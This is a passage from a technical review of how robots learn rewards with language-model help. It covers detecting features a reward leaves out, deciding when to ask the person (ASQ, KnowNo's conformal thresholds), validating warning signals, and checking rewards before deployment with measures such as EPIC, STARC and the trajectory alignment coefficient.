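where u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets the cost of effort. Suppose someone twists the gripper to level the cup and lowers the arm slightly in the process. If height is the only feature the robot knows, the twist looks like a very inefficient way to lower the arm, so β is small.

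In a study with 12 people, the robot used this estimate to decide how much to learn from each push. When the pushes concerned a feature it lacked, its regret was significantly lower than that of a robot that learned fully from every push. When the feature was known, there was no significant difference. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes to the robot's behaviour, but not that it did the task significantly better. The estimate kept the robot from learning something false, but the robot still couldn't learn the preference that depended on the missing feature.

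Engineers wrote the features in these experiments, but the calculation would be the same for a list from a language model. The more features the list has, the more likely it is that some combination of them fits a given detour, and then β stays high. A longer list therefore leaves fewer things out but makes the remaining omissions harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues conclude that a robot with a rich set of possible rewards needs many and varied demonstrations before it can tell that none of them is right.

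### Omissions that no demonstration reveals

The table shows how each method would respond to a drill that the reward ignores. These responses are inferred from the methods' rules, not measured in an experiment, and the table assumes that ALGAE can compare paths reliably.

| What the demonstrations contain | PLGA | ALGAE | Inferred confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detours around the drill in some scenes, no drill in others | Alarm | Alarm, if it compares a demonstration with a detour | Lower confidence |
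| The same detour around the drill every time | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Detours that a listed feature explains equally well | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| No drill in the way | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

PLGA misses a detour that is the same in every demonstration, because it detects only differences between demonstrations. ALGAE can miss a rare detour, because it draws one demonstration at random for each comparison. If only one in ten demonstrations contains the detour, the loop has a 90% chance of stopping at the first check. Comparing the robot's path with every demonstration would fix this with little extra computation.

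A better rule can't fix the case in the last row. If the drill is never in the way, a person who cares about drills and a person who doesn't will give the same demonstrations, so every method that relies on them will accept the current reward. This may happen often. If a preference affects one scene in ten and the scenes are independent, there is a 35% chance that none of ten demonstrations will involve it. It takes 29 demonstrations to bring that chance below 5%, and a household robot will rarely get that many for one task.

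Newer methods have the same limit, since they can't ask about a feature that nobody listed. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) notes that people can't convey how a robot should treat a feature that stays constant or rarely appears in the training scenes. The robot can ask for more demonstrations about a neglected feature, but only if the feature is on a list of candidates, and a language model supplies the prior over which candidates matter. *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) also takes a candidate list as given and mentions a language model as one possible source of that list.

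Even after a mismatch is detected, PLGA and ALGAE rely on a language model to identify the missing feature, and this may be the same model that overlooked it. A second query can still repair the oversight because it gives the model more information. The instruction "throw away the can" did not point GPT-4 to drills, but the second prompt adds that the person behaved differently with a drill on the floor. A second query is much less likely to help when the true preference is implausible under the model's prior, and Peng and colleagues state that ALGAE works only where that prior agrees with the behaviour the person wants.

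Suppose someone steers the robot around one rug because their cat sleeps there. The language model is given only the fact that one scene had a rug and the other didn't, so it may infer that the person wants to protect delicate fabrics. PLGA would adopt this explanation without testing it against the demonstrations. ALGAE would fit a new reward and check whether the best path under that reward matched the person's. But a reward for avoiding rugs predicts the same detour as a reward for avoiding the cat's bed, so the wrong feature would pass this check. The robot would then keep avoiding rugs even after the cat had started sleeping on a floor cushion instead.

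The inferred-confidence method avoids this problem because it proposes no repair. A system could use it to detect that a feature may be missing, then ask the person to name the feature. Any of these methods can be informative before deployment only if someone chooses the scenes deliberately. An evaluator could place objects from the person's home on the robot's shortest path, one at a time, and ask the person to demonstrate the task again each time. The evaluator should pick the objects by walking through the rooms rather than from the language model's list, which would leave out the same things as the reward.

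## Can the robot tell when to ask?

Repeating a demonstration for every object in the home takes a lot of the person's time. Answering a question whenever the robot's reward is in doubt would take less, but a language model can be wrong even when its output shows no sign of doubt.

Suppose the robot has seen the curved handover, and the language model gives "avoid the laptop" and "stay near the person" a probability of 50% each. This is *uncertainty*. The robot can detect from the probabilities that both answers are plausible, and a question would settle which is right. Now suppose the model gives "avoid the laptop" 98%, but the person only wants the mug near them. This is an *error*, and the robot can't detect it from the probabilities, because they would be the same if the model were right. PLGA's entropy threshold could make the robot ask in the first case if the designer set it low enough.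 But a threshold low enough to make it ask in the second case, where the entropy is only 0.10, would make it ask about almost everything.

Repeating the query doesn't reliably expose an error either. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) queried a language model 20 times per decision, with different examples in the prompt each time. In some scenarios the model never chose the correct option, so that option's estimated probability was zero.

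### Finding what the demonstrations left open

A robot can also look for uncertainty in the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues developed Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) for cases where a person keeps a cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. Ordinary IRL treats this variation as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter. But the person may care about the laptop and have found it hard to control everything at once.

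ASQ represents this by giving each feature its own attention level β, where Bobu and colleagues used a single β for the whole demonstration:

P(trajectory) = exp(β₁w₁ × (total of feature 1) + β₂w₂ × (total of feature 2) + …) / Z

Only the product of β and w affects the probability. If that product is zero for the laptop, the person may be indifferent to the laptop (w = 0) or may not have attended to it (β = 0), and no analysis of the same demonstrations can distinguish these cases.

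The robot can at least find out which features are in this position. People tend to keep a feature they attend to within a narrow range, so ASQ computes each feature's variance across the demonstrations. To judge whether a variance is high, it simulates a demonstrator for each possible subset of attended features and records the resulting variances. It then compares all hypotheses about which features the person neglected. In this invented example, the observed variance in laptop distance has a likelihood of 0.05 if the person attended to that distance and 0.4 if they didn't. For the cup's tilt, the likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.02.

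| Neglected features | Likelihood | Probability, if all four start equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 11% |
| Laptop distance | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 85% |
| Cup tilt | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | under 1% |
| Both | 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 | 3% |

The robot picks the most probable hypothesis, tells the person "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations that focus on that distance. The learner then fits one set of weights to all the data. For the new demonstrations, it assumes high attention to the laptop and low attention to everything else, and for the old ones it assumes the reverse.

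The language model is used to shorten the list of features, because the number of hypotheses doubles with each feature and reaches 256 for eight. GPT-5.2 judges each feature separately. Its prompt tells it to answer yes only if a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome from ignoring the feature, and to answer no in unclear cases. This avoids pointless questions about forks and apples, but it also means the robot won't ask about a feature that matters only to this person. An error in the prior can therefore prevent the question that would have revealed the error.

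In simulation, a JACO arm learned to carry coffee from ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five more demonstrations. ASQ learned a better reward than two baselines that asked about random features, in all four single-feature cases and all six pairs, though the size of the gain varied. It did nearly as well as a version that knew which features the demonstrator had neglected. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the reward was good from the start, because attending to the other three features happened to produce good heights. ASQ kept its advantage when the researchers added four irrelevant objects and GPT-5.2's filter. However, the test favoured ASQ because the simulated people followed the same kind of attention model as the simulations used to calibrate the detector.

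Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a physical Franka arm. The robot either gave no guidance, showed the path it currently estimated to be best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed a path, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward among the test trajectories. The differences are statistically significant but small.

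Most of the benefit came from knowing what each demonstration was about. When the learner weighted all demonstrations equally, the reward fell by 0.017, even after the feature had been named. When it weighted them according to what they were about in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. That weighting is justified only if the robot has asked, so asking is still useful, but the demonstrations themselves were not clearly better. Participants who had only seen the robot's path often misidentified the problem.

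The experimenters always supplied the correct feature, so the study didn't test whether ASQ can detect neglect in real people. They also told participants to care about all four features, which rules out genuine indifference. The robot's question was also ambiguous. According to Merker and colleagues, some participants took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved as far away as they could. The standard deviation of the distance from the person rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 when the robot named that feature. Under ASQ's rule, such a wide spread would suggest that people had paid less attention to that distance.

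### Choosing a threshold that limits mistakes

ASQ provides no limit on how often the robot will act wrongly without asking. KnowNo, the system that Ren and colleagues introduced, sets its threshold to control that rate. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. KnowNo chooses actions for a robot that follows instructions, and doesn't learn a reward. It works in four steps:

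1. A language model lists four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

The threshold comes from calibration tasks for which someone has labelled the right option. Each task gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. With N tasks and an allowed failure rate ε, KnowNo sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

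k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

If that score is q, the threshold is 1 − q.

Suppose the model gave these probabilities to the right option in nine calibration tasks: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For a failure rate of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score (one minus the probability) is 0.70, so the probability threshold is 0.30. A person then tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. There are two bowls on the counter, and the person means the plastic one.

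| Probability of plastic bowl | Probability of metal bowl | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.35 | Both | Asks |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | Plastic | Acts correctly |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | Metal | Puts metal in the microwave |

Conformal prediction limits how often errors like the one in the last row occur, but doesn't detect individual errors. If the new task comes from the same source as the nine calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks among them. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the right option passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. With a worse model, the threshold is lower, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two option letters, KnowNo still met its target but needed help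 in 86% of kitchen tasks, compared with 67% with a stronger model.

A stricter target needs more calibration data. With nine calibration tasks and an allowed failure rate of 5%, k is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the robot must keep every option and always ask.

### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new tasks, so the success rate with a particular set may be lower. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stronger guarantee, which holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. For the nine tasks above, their formula guarantees only about 46% success at that level of confidence. They used 400 tasks and tightened the threshold to compensate.

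The guarantee also holds only if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen trials, the target was 85%. KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks because the arm sometimes failed, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

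A new home or user can break the first condition. Suppose a new user has unusual preferences, and in half of the tasks the model assigns a score below 0.30 to the option they want. The robot will then keep the right option only half the time, and nothing in its output will show that the 80% guarantee no longer applies. Even without such a change, the average can hide large differences between people. If four users in five always get what they want and the fifth never does, the success rate is still 80%, which meets the guarantee.

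*When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a robust version of conformal prediction that adds a margin to the cut-off score. The margin is large enough to cover any new distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. In the bowl example, adding 0.1 raises the score from 0.70 to 0.80 and lowers the threshold to 0.20, so the robot keeps more options. The designer must still choose how different the new home may be, and the guarantee does not cover a household that differs by more.

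The number of questions a robot must ask to meet its guaranteed success rate depends on how good the language model's probabilities are. *AmbiK* (2025) tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on written kitchen tasks with ambiguities about preferences, common sense or safety. The methods did poorly, and *AmbiK* concludes that a language model's output probabilities are probably an inadequate measure of uncertainty.

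Two successors from 2026 have the model rate its uncertainty in words and numbers. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the model scores how well the outcome of each possible behaviour fits the instruction, and the prompt rules out scores of exactly 0 or 1. If several options fit, the model writes a question presenting them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) separates uncertainty about the request from confidence in the action. The model judges whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference, and the agent must ask for clarification if the rating reaches a threshold. Separating the two is closer to what reward learning needs, because a robot can be sure how to carry a mug but unsure where the person wants it. However, the rating still comes from the model whose assumptions are in question.

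### Checking the warning signal against real failures

Uncertainty can also be about the wrong thing. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. A learned model predicted where each candidate movement would lead, and a planner chose the movement with the lowest cost:

cost = distance to goal + λ × risk

Engineers often use the model's uncertainty as the risk term. Wang measured that uncertainty as the disagreement between three copies of the model, and compared it with three signals more directly related to actual collisions: the shortest distance to an obstacle according to the robot's laser scanner, the predicted time until a collision, and the output of a small network trained on records of past collisions.

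| Risk signal | Collisions at λ = 0 | At λ = 1 | At λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Trained collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Shortest distance to obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The crash rate rose from 26% to 34% as the planner avoided uncertainty more strongly. The model's uncertainty was highest in open areas where it had little data. Once it had observed a moving obstacle, it could predict the robot's surroundings well, so its uncertainty was low near some of the most dangerous places. Each rate comes from 200 episodes and has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so part of the increase could be chance. The results are stronger evidence that avoiding uncertainty failed to help than that it did harm.

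Wang recommends validating any warning signal against real failure labels before using it. One measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher warning value than a randomly chosen success. A useless signal has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. For example, suppose two failures have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.1, and two successes have 0.5 and 0.2. The first failure ranks above both successes, but the second, a confident error, ranks below both, so the AUC is 0.5. Wang suggests rejecting a signal with an AUC below 0.65 or a correlation with failure weaker than 0.3. Model uncertainty had an AUC of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.11, so it would have failed both tests. The collision predictor had an AUC of 0.97.

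The experiment had no language model and no person with preferences, and Wang limits the claim to settings with hidden information and sharp penalties. But language models show a similar weakness. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied models that had to work out which piece an instruction referred to. The entropy of their stated beliefs predicted their mistakes with an AUC between 0.55 and 0.66, a range mostly below Wang's cut-off.

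To apply the rule to a language-model prior, an evaluator would need cases in which the person's true ranking is known, and would check whether the robot was more uncertain when its reward ranked behaviours wrongly. These cases are harder to collect than navigation failures because a person has to label each one, while a simulator records collisions automatically. Wang's predictor learned from about 50,000 labelled steps. If an evaluator has only 100 labelled cases and 10 are failures, an AUC of 0.65 has a margin of error of about 0.2, which is too wide to tell whether the robot's uncertainty predicts failures better than chance.

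### Whether questions uncover hidden goals

A robot must also ask useful questions and interpret the answers correctly. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested this on 500 planning problems from five domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each problem, the person had several goals, but the robot knew only some of them. The language model had to name all the goals from the known ones, a description of the world, and the plan the person expected the robot to follow.

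No model asked a question unprompted, but the prompt called for a final answer and left little room for questions. In a second experiment, the models had to write questions, and another language model that knew the true goals answered in the person's place. For two of the models, the table gives the share of problems in which the model named every true goal and no others, with and without the answers. The prompt wording was the same in both cases.

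| Domain | Gemma-4-26B: without / with answers | Qwen3.5-27B: without / with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% / 42% | 19% / 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% / 18% | 24% / 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% / 32% | 39% / 31% |
| Rovers | 22% / 21% | 52% / 37% |
| Satellite | 4% / 8% | 12% / 11% |

Asking questions helped a great deal in Blocksworld. In the other four domains, it made little difference to Gemma, and Qwen did worse. One reason is that the models more often added goals the person didn't have. With questions, the share of answers containing such goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. An invented goal could be as harmful as a missing one, because the robot would act on a wish nobody expressed.

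The simulated person accounts for some of this. It sometimes gave false information, such as saying that the robot's list of goals was already complete. At other times it listed the true goals, which made the task easier than Sikes and Sreedharan intended. These were also fairly small open models, so the results may not carry over to stronger ones. But newer models don't necessarily ask more. In the study of ambiguous references, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns with images and 23.8% of turns with text, while its successor GPT-5.5 asked in only 6.2% and 8.8%.

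### The cost to the person

KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials when a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. A simpler threshold with the same rate of correct plans asked even more often, at 72% of steps and in every trial. Someone also had to label KnowNo's 400 calibration examples, which took about 1.5 hours for tasks with one decision and 4 hours for longer ones. Repeating this for each household would take more of the person's time than most of the demonstrations described so far.

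*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes people always answer correctly and doesn't consider how easy its questions are to answer. But people make mistakes when they're tired. If a robot asks in 67% of tasks and the person answers a tenth of those questions wrongly, the success rate can fall by nearly seven percentage points, and KnowNo's guarantee no longer holds.

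KnowNo also has the robot ask whenever more than one option passes the threshold, regardless of how much a mistake would matter. A designer could instead have the robot weigh the bother of a question against the expected harm from a mistake. If coffee on a laptop is 100 times as bad as an interruption, a question is worthwhile whenever the chance of a spill exceeds 1%. Asking which of two equally clean mugs to use is rarely worthwhile. This calculation needs a trustworthy probability, so it can't prevent a confident error, but it would keep the robot from interrupting the person over choices that hardly matter.

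Knowing what the robot was unsure about didn't make teaching noticeably easier in the ASQ study. Participants reported about the same workload in all three conditions, and each demonstration took around 15 to 17 seconds. Five of the 12 participants preferred the robot to name the feature, five preferred to see its path, and two preferred no guidance. One of those two said that knowing exactly what confused the robot meant thinking harder about how to correct it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the uncertain feature matters at all. A person who doesn't care about the laptop could then say no instead of giving three more demonstrations.

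## Can a reward function be checked without running the robot?

A reward function can score a path that no robot has taken, so an evaluator can compare its scores for a few recorded or simulated paths with the user's judgement before the robot moves. Watching a trained robot can be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) points out that a robot may fail with a good reward because its training went badly, and may succeed with a bad one. In the paper's example, a user ranks three places in the order A, B, C. A robot that has learned the order A, C, B still goes to A, so an observer sees nothing wrong. If A becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the user's last choice.

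### Comparing rankings

The simplest check is to have the person put a few trajectories in order and see whether the reward gives the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, express the agreement as a number, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of trajectory pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q), which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Computing it doesn't require knowing the person's true reward function.

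Here are four handover paths. The person's true reward subtracts 1 for each second of movement and 3 for each second over the laptop, as before. The last column uses the faulty laptop penalty of 0.5 instead of 3.

| Path | Duration | Time over the laptop | True reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: curve around the laptop | 3 s | 0 s | −3 | −3 |
| B: straight across | 2 s | 1 s | −5 | −2.5 |
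| C: slowly across | 4 s | 2 s | −10 | −5 |
| D: hover over the laptop | 10 s | 8 s | −34 | −14 |

The person's order is A, B, C, D, and the faulty reward's is B, A, C, D. Only A and B are swapped, so five of the six pairs agree and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. But an arm that maximises this reward carries the coffee over the laptop. A reward that swapped only C and D would also get 0.67, and the arm would take the curve, as the person wants. Even with the order A, D, C, B, which has a coefficient of 0, the arm takes the curve unless something blocks it, in which case the arm hovers over the keyboard.

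The coefficient gives every pair of trajectories equal weight, but an optimiser favours the trajectories with the highest reward. The longer the list, the less an error at the top lowers the coefficient. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, so if only the best two are swapped, the coefficient is still 0.97. An evaluator should therefore also check whether the trajectory with the highest reward is the one the person ranked first and, if it isn't, how bad that trajectory would be.

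An error lower in the ranking can matter too. In Muslimani and colleagues' example with a coefficient of 0.67, a car's reward is 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so it scores above staying parked, although most people would rather stay parked. The error does no harm while a safe drive is possible, but when the risky style is the only way to drive, the car will choose it over staying parked.

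The result also depends on which trajectories the person ranks. If all the trajectories come from one part of the room, the coefficient can't reveal errors elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that differ visibly in behaviour, such as those from robots partly trained on different rewards. In a grid world of 16 squares, where an agent must find food and water, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. A robot can go wrong in many more ways in a kitchen, so 12 trajectories may not be enough there.

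Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the grid world, with and without the coefficient. They picked the reward that led to better behaviour 93% of the time with it and 65% without it. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so it had none of the inconsistency of human judgement.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game, to match preferences one of the researchers had given after watching clips. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who didn't. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people,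 a standard error that large is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did.

The practitioners who saw the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also built a version that a learner can maximise directly:

average of y × tanh(α × (R(A) − R(B)))

Here y is 1 if the person prefers trajectory A and −1 if they prefer B, and α sets how sharply the function responds to a difference in reward. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, a single wrong answer has limited influence. The researchers prove that, as α grows without limit, wrong answers don't change which reward is best on average if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. But once a learner has trained on a person's rankings, a high coefficient on those rankings is no longer independent evidence, so the evaluator has to keep some rankings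 out of training.

The Lunar Lander study assumed that the eight features could express what the expert wanted. When a language model supplies the feature list, that assumption also needs checking. If no choice of weights brings the coefficient close to 1, either the person's ranking is inconsistent or the list lacks something they care about.

### Rewards that look different but lead to the same behaviour

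Sometimes the evaluator can compare the reward with another one, such as the true reward in a simulation. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because two rewards can give different scores but still favor the same path by the same amount. Suppose an engineer adds a progress bonus to the handover, so that the arm gains points as it approaches the person and loses them if it moves back. Every complete handover earns the same total bonus, say 10. The straight path then scores 5 instead of −5, and the curve scores 7 instead of −3, which is still 2 more than the straight path.

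This is *potential shaping*, which engineers use to speed up learning. If Φ(s) is the progress made by state s, the shaped reward for moving from s to s′ with action a is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The method of Gleave and colleagues, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes the effects of shaping and of scale, neither of which changes the best behaviour. It begins with *canonicalisation*, which converts all shaped versions of a reward to one standard form:

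C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. To see why the shaping disappears, let m be the average of Φ over the random states. Replacing R by R′ changes the four terms by these amounts:

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- Φ(s) − γm
- γm − γ²m

They add up to zero, so R and R′ have the same standard form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between two standardised rewards over a sample of movements. The scale of the rewards does not affect ρ. EPIC defines the distance between the rewards as √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

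EPIC can detect differences that a test run would miss. Two of Gleave and colleagues' grid-world rewards lead to the same route when the robot never slips, but on a slippery floor, one of them makes it worthwhile to stay farther from a cliff. A test on a dry floor would not reveal this difference, but the EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces Standardised Reward Comparison, a family of distances that also ignores a difference EPIC counts. Suppose a fast movement spills coffee one time in ten. One reward subtracts 10 for each spill, and another subtracts 1 for each fast movement. On average both subtract 1 per fast movement, so they rank all policies identically and their STARC distance is 0. If a better lid reduces spills to one in a hundred fast movements, the average penalties become 0.1 and 1. STARC therefore has to use the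 probabilities of the place where the robot will work. With those probabilities, the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, which is the standard for a match used here.

### What a small distance guarantees

A distance is useful before deployment if a small value means that little can go wrong. For EPIC, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ / (1 − γ) × distance

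where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K measures how well the sampled movements cover the movements that the two rewards' best policies would make. If such a policy makes some movement a thousand times as often as it appears in the sample, K is at least 1,000.

The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and ‖R‖ = 1, the total reward lies between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. Even if K has its lowest possible value, 1, the right-hand side is 1,600 times the distance, so the bound improves on that limit only if the distance is below 0.125. If K is 1,000, the distance must be below 0.000125.

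Gleave and colleagues showed why coverage matters with a deliberately bad reward called Mirage, in a maze where the agent must go around a wall. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from examples of the true one. The last column shows the true reward the agent received after training on each. Training on the true reward itself led to −5.2.

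| Reward | Distance, random movements | Distance, expert movements | Distance, both mixed | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from examples | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On either random or expert movements alone, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the learned reward did, because those movements rarely reached the distant spot. Only the mixture revealed the mismatch, because its expert movements took the agent around the wall and its random ones took it away from the goal. An evaluator who samples only good handovers could similarly miss a bonus for hovering over the laptop.

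STARC has a more informative bound, because it compares the loss with what is at stake in the environment:

regret ≤ U × (best possible total − worst possible total) × distance

U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse, that a large distance always leads to high regret for some pair of policies. EPIC has neither property when regret is measured this way. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

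In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement, however, the distance could only be estimated from samples. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target and 1.38 for a random reward. The order was right, so the estimates can help an evaluator choose between candidate rewards, but they don't show whether the best candidate is good enough.

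According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC evaluates a learned reward on movements outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. Standardising the reward can therefore introduce errors that the robot would never encounter.

Ordinary accuracy tests raise the same concern about coverage. Fluri and colleagues (2025) show that, in general, low error on the data does not guarantee low regret. Skalse and colleagues explain that a test set can establish only that a reward is accurate on the test data, while optimising the reward takes the robot to other situations. If hovering over the laptop makes up 0.1% of the test data and the reward overrates it by 10 points, the average error rises by only 0.01. But if those 10 points make hovering the highest-scoring plan, the arm will hover every time. The pairwise accuracies for Masked IRL and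 GIFT have this limitation because both were measured on ready-made trajectories.

When there is no true reward to compare with, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from several methods or data sets and trusting the largest group that agrees. If those rewards share a language-model prior, their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct, because the prior may have introduced the same mistake into all of them.

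### Certifying a reward with a few questions

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to test whether an agent's behaviour fits a person's values using as few questions as possible. They proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can cover an infinite set of environments.

A linear reward shows how this is possible. Suppose the reward subtracts a for each second of movement and b for each second over the laptop. The person's values are a = 1 and b = 3. The evaluator asks which path scores higher in two scenes:

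- In one, the arm can avoid a second over the laptop by moving for two extra seconds. The person would take the detour, so a correct answer requires b > 2a.
- In the other, the detour takes four extra seconds. The person would go straight, so a correct answer requires b < 4a.

A reward that passes both questions has a positive a and a b between 2a and 4a. It therefore gives the right answer for every detour of up to two seconds or of four seconds or more, in any number of scenes. Only detours between two and four seconds remain uncertain, and further questions can narrow that range.

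The certificate holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of these two features. If the reward code also contains a bonus for passing over a phone, neither question will reveal it, because neither scene has a phone. The person's answers must also be correct, and the agent must act on the reward it has. Brown and colleagues analyse exact verification for rational agents and use heuristic and approximate tests in grid worlds and a driving simulation. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) explains that an exact check is impractical for driving, which has far too many possible states to sample the policy in each one.

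Such a test is better for checking the weights a language-model prior supplies than for checking its list of features. An evaluator who knows that QuickLAP's reward is linear can ask the person questions like these, then check whether the learned weights fall within the range the answers allow. The answers can't establish that the list of features is complete.

### What the person expects to happen

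A reward can also go wrong because the person misunderstands the robot. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has confused the switches. Any reward that leads the agent to the safe switch would seem to the supervisor to lead it to the unsafe one, so no single reward function is correct both in the real world and in the world the supervisor imagines.

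Mechergui and Sreedharan start instead from a person's expectations about outcomes, such as "the robot reaches the table" or "the mug is never over the laptop". Each expectation limits how often the robot should visit certain states. A reward is *misspecified* if the person believes it will satisfy all their expectations, but at least one of the robot's best policies violates one of them. By this definition, an evaluator should show people the outcomes of the robot's actions, not just the actions themselves.

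Their algorithm works backwards from the reward to the person's expectations. It assumes the person chose a reward whose best policies would do what the person wants in the world as they imagine it. In that imagined world, any state that every best policy visits might be a goal, and any state that no best policy visits might be forbidden. The robot then looks for a plan in the real world that reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states. If no such plan exists, it asks the person about the states in conflict, for example "do I need to avoid this?", and tries again.

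In grid worlds with up to 144 squares, the algorithm needed an average of 1.4 to 14 questions, depending on the task, and its plans violated no expectations. Plans from a simplified version of an earlier method, which treats the stated reward as a clue to the real one, violated about one to six expectations. The program answered its own questions from the known expectations, so no person took part. The robot also had a complete model of the person's beliefs, which would be hard to obtain in a home.

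The inference fails when a language model has written the reward, because the reward then reflects the model's expectations, not the person's. Suppose the model leaves the laptop out of the reward, so the best path runs over it. The algorithm would infer that the person must not mind coffee being carried over the laptop, since otherwise they would have chosen a different reward. It would therefore never query the person about the one state that mattered. An evaluator would have to collect the person's expectations separately and compare the robot's plan with them.

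### Measuring the cost of an unresolved choice

A person's data often fit several possible rewards. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write that most reward learners pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose calculating the loss under every candidate reward and choosing the action whose worst loss is smallest. They call this minimized loss the *uninformativeness* of the data.

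In this invented example, the demonstrations fit both "avoid the laptop" and "stay near the person", and the laptop is now next to the person. The table gives the regret of each path under each reading.

| Path | If the person wants to protect the laptop | If the person wants the mug near them | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to both | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Far from both | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| In between | 2 | 1 | 2 |

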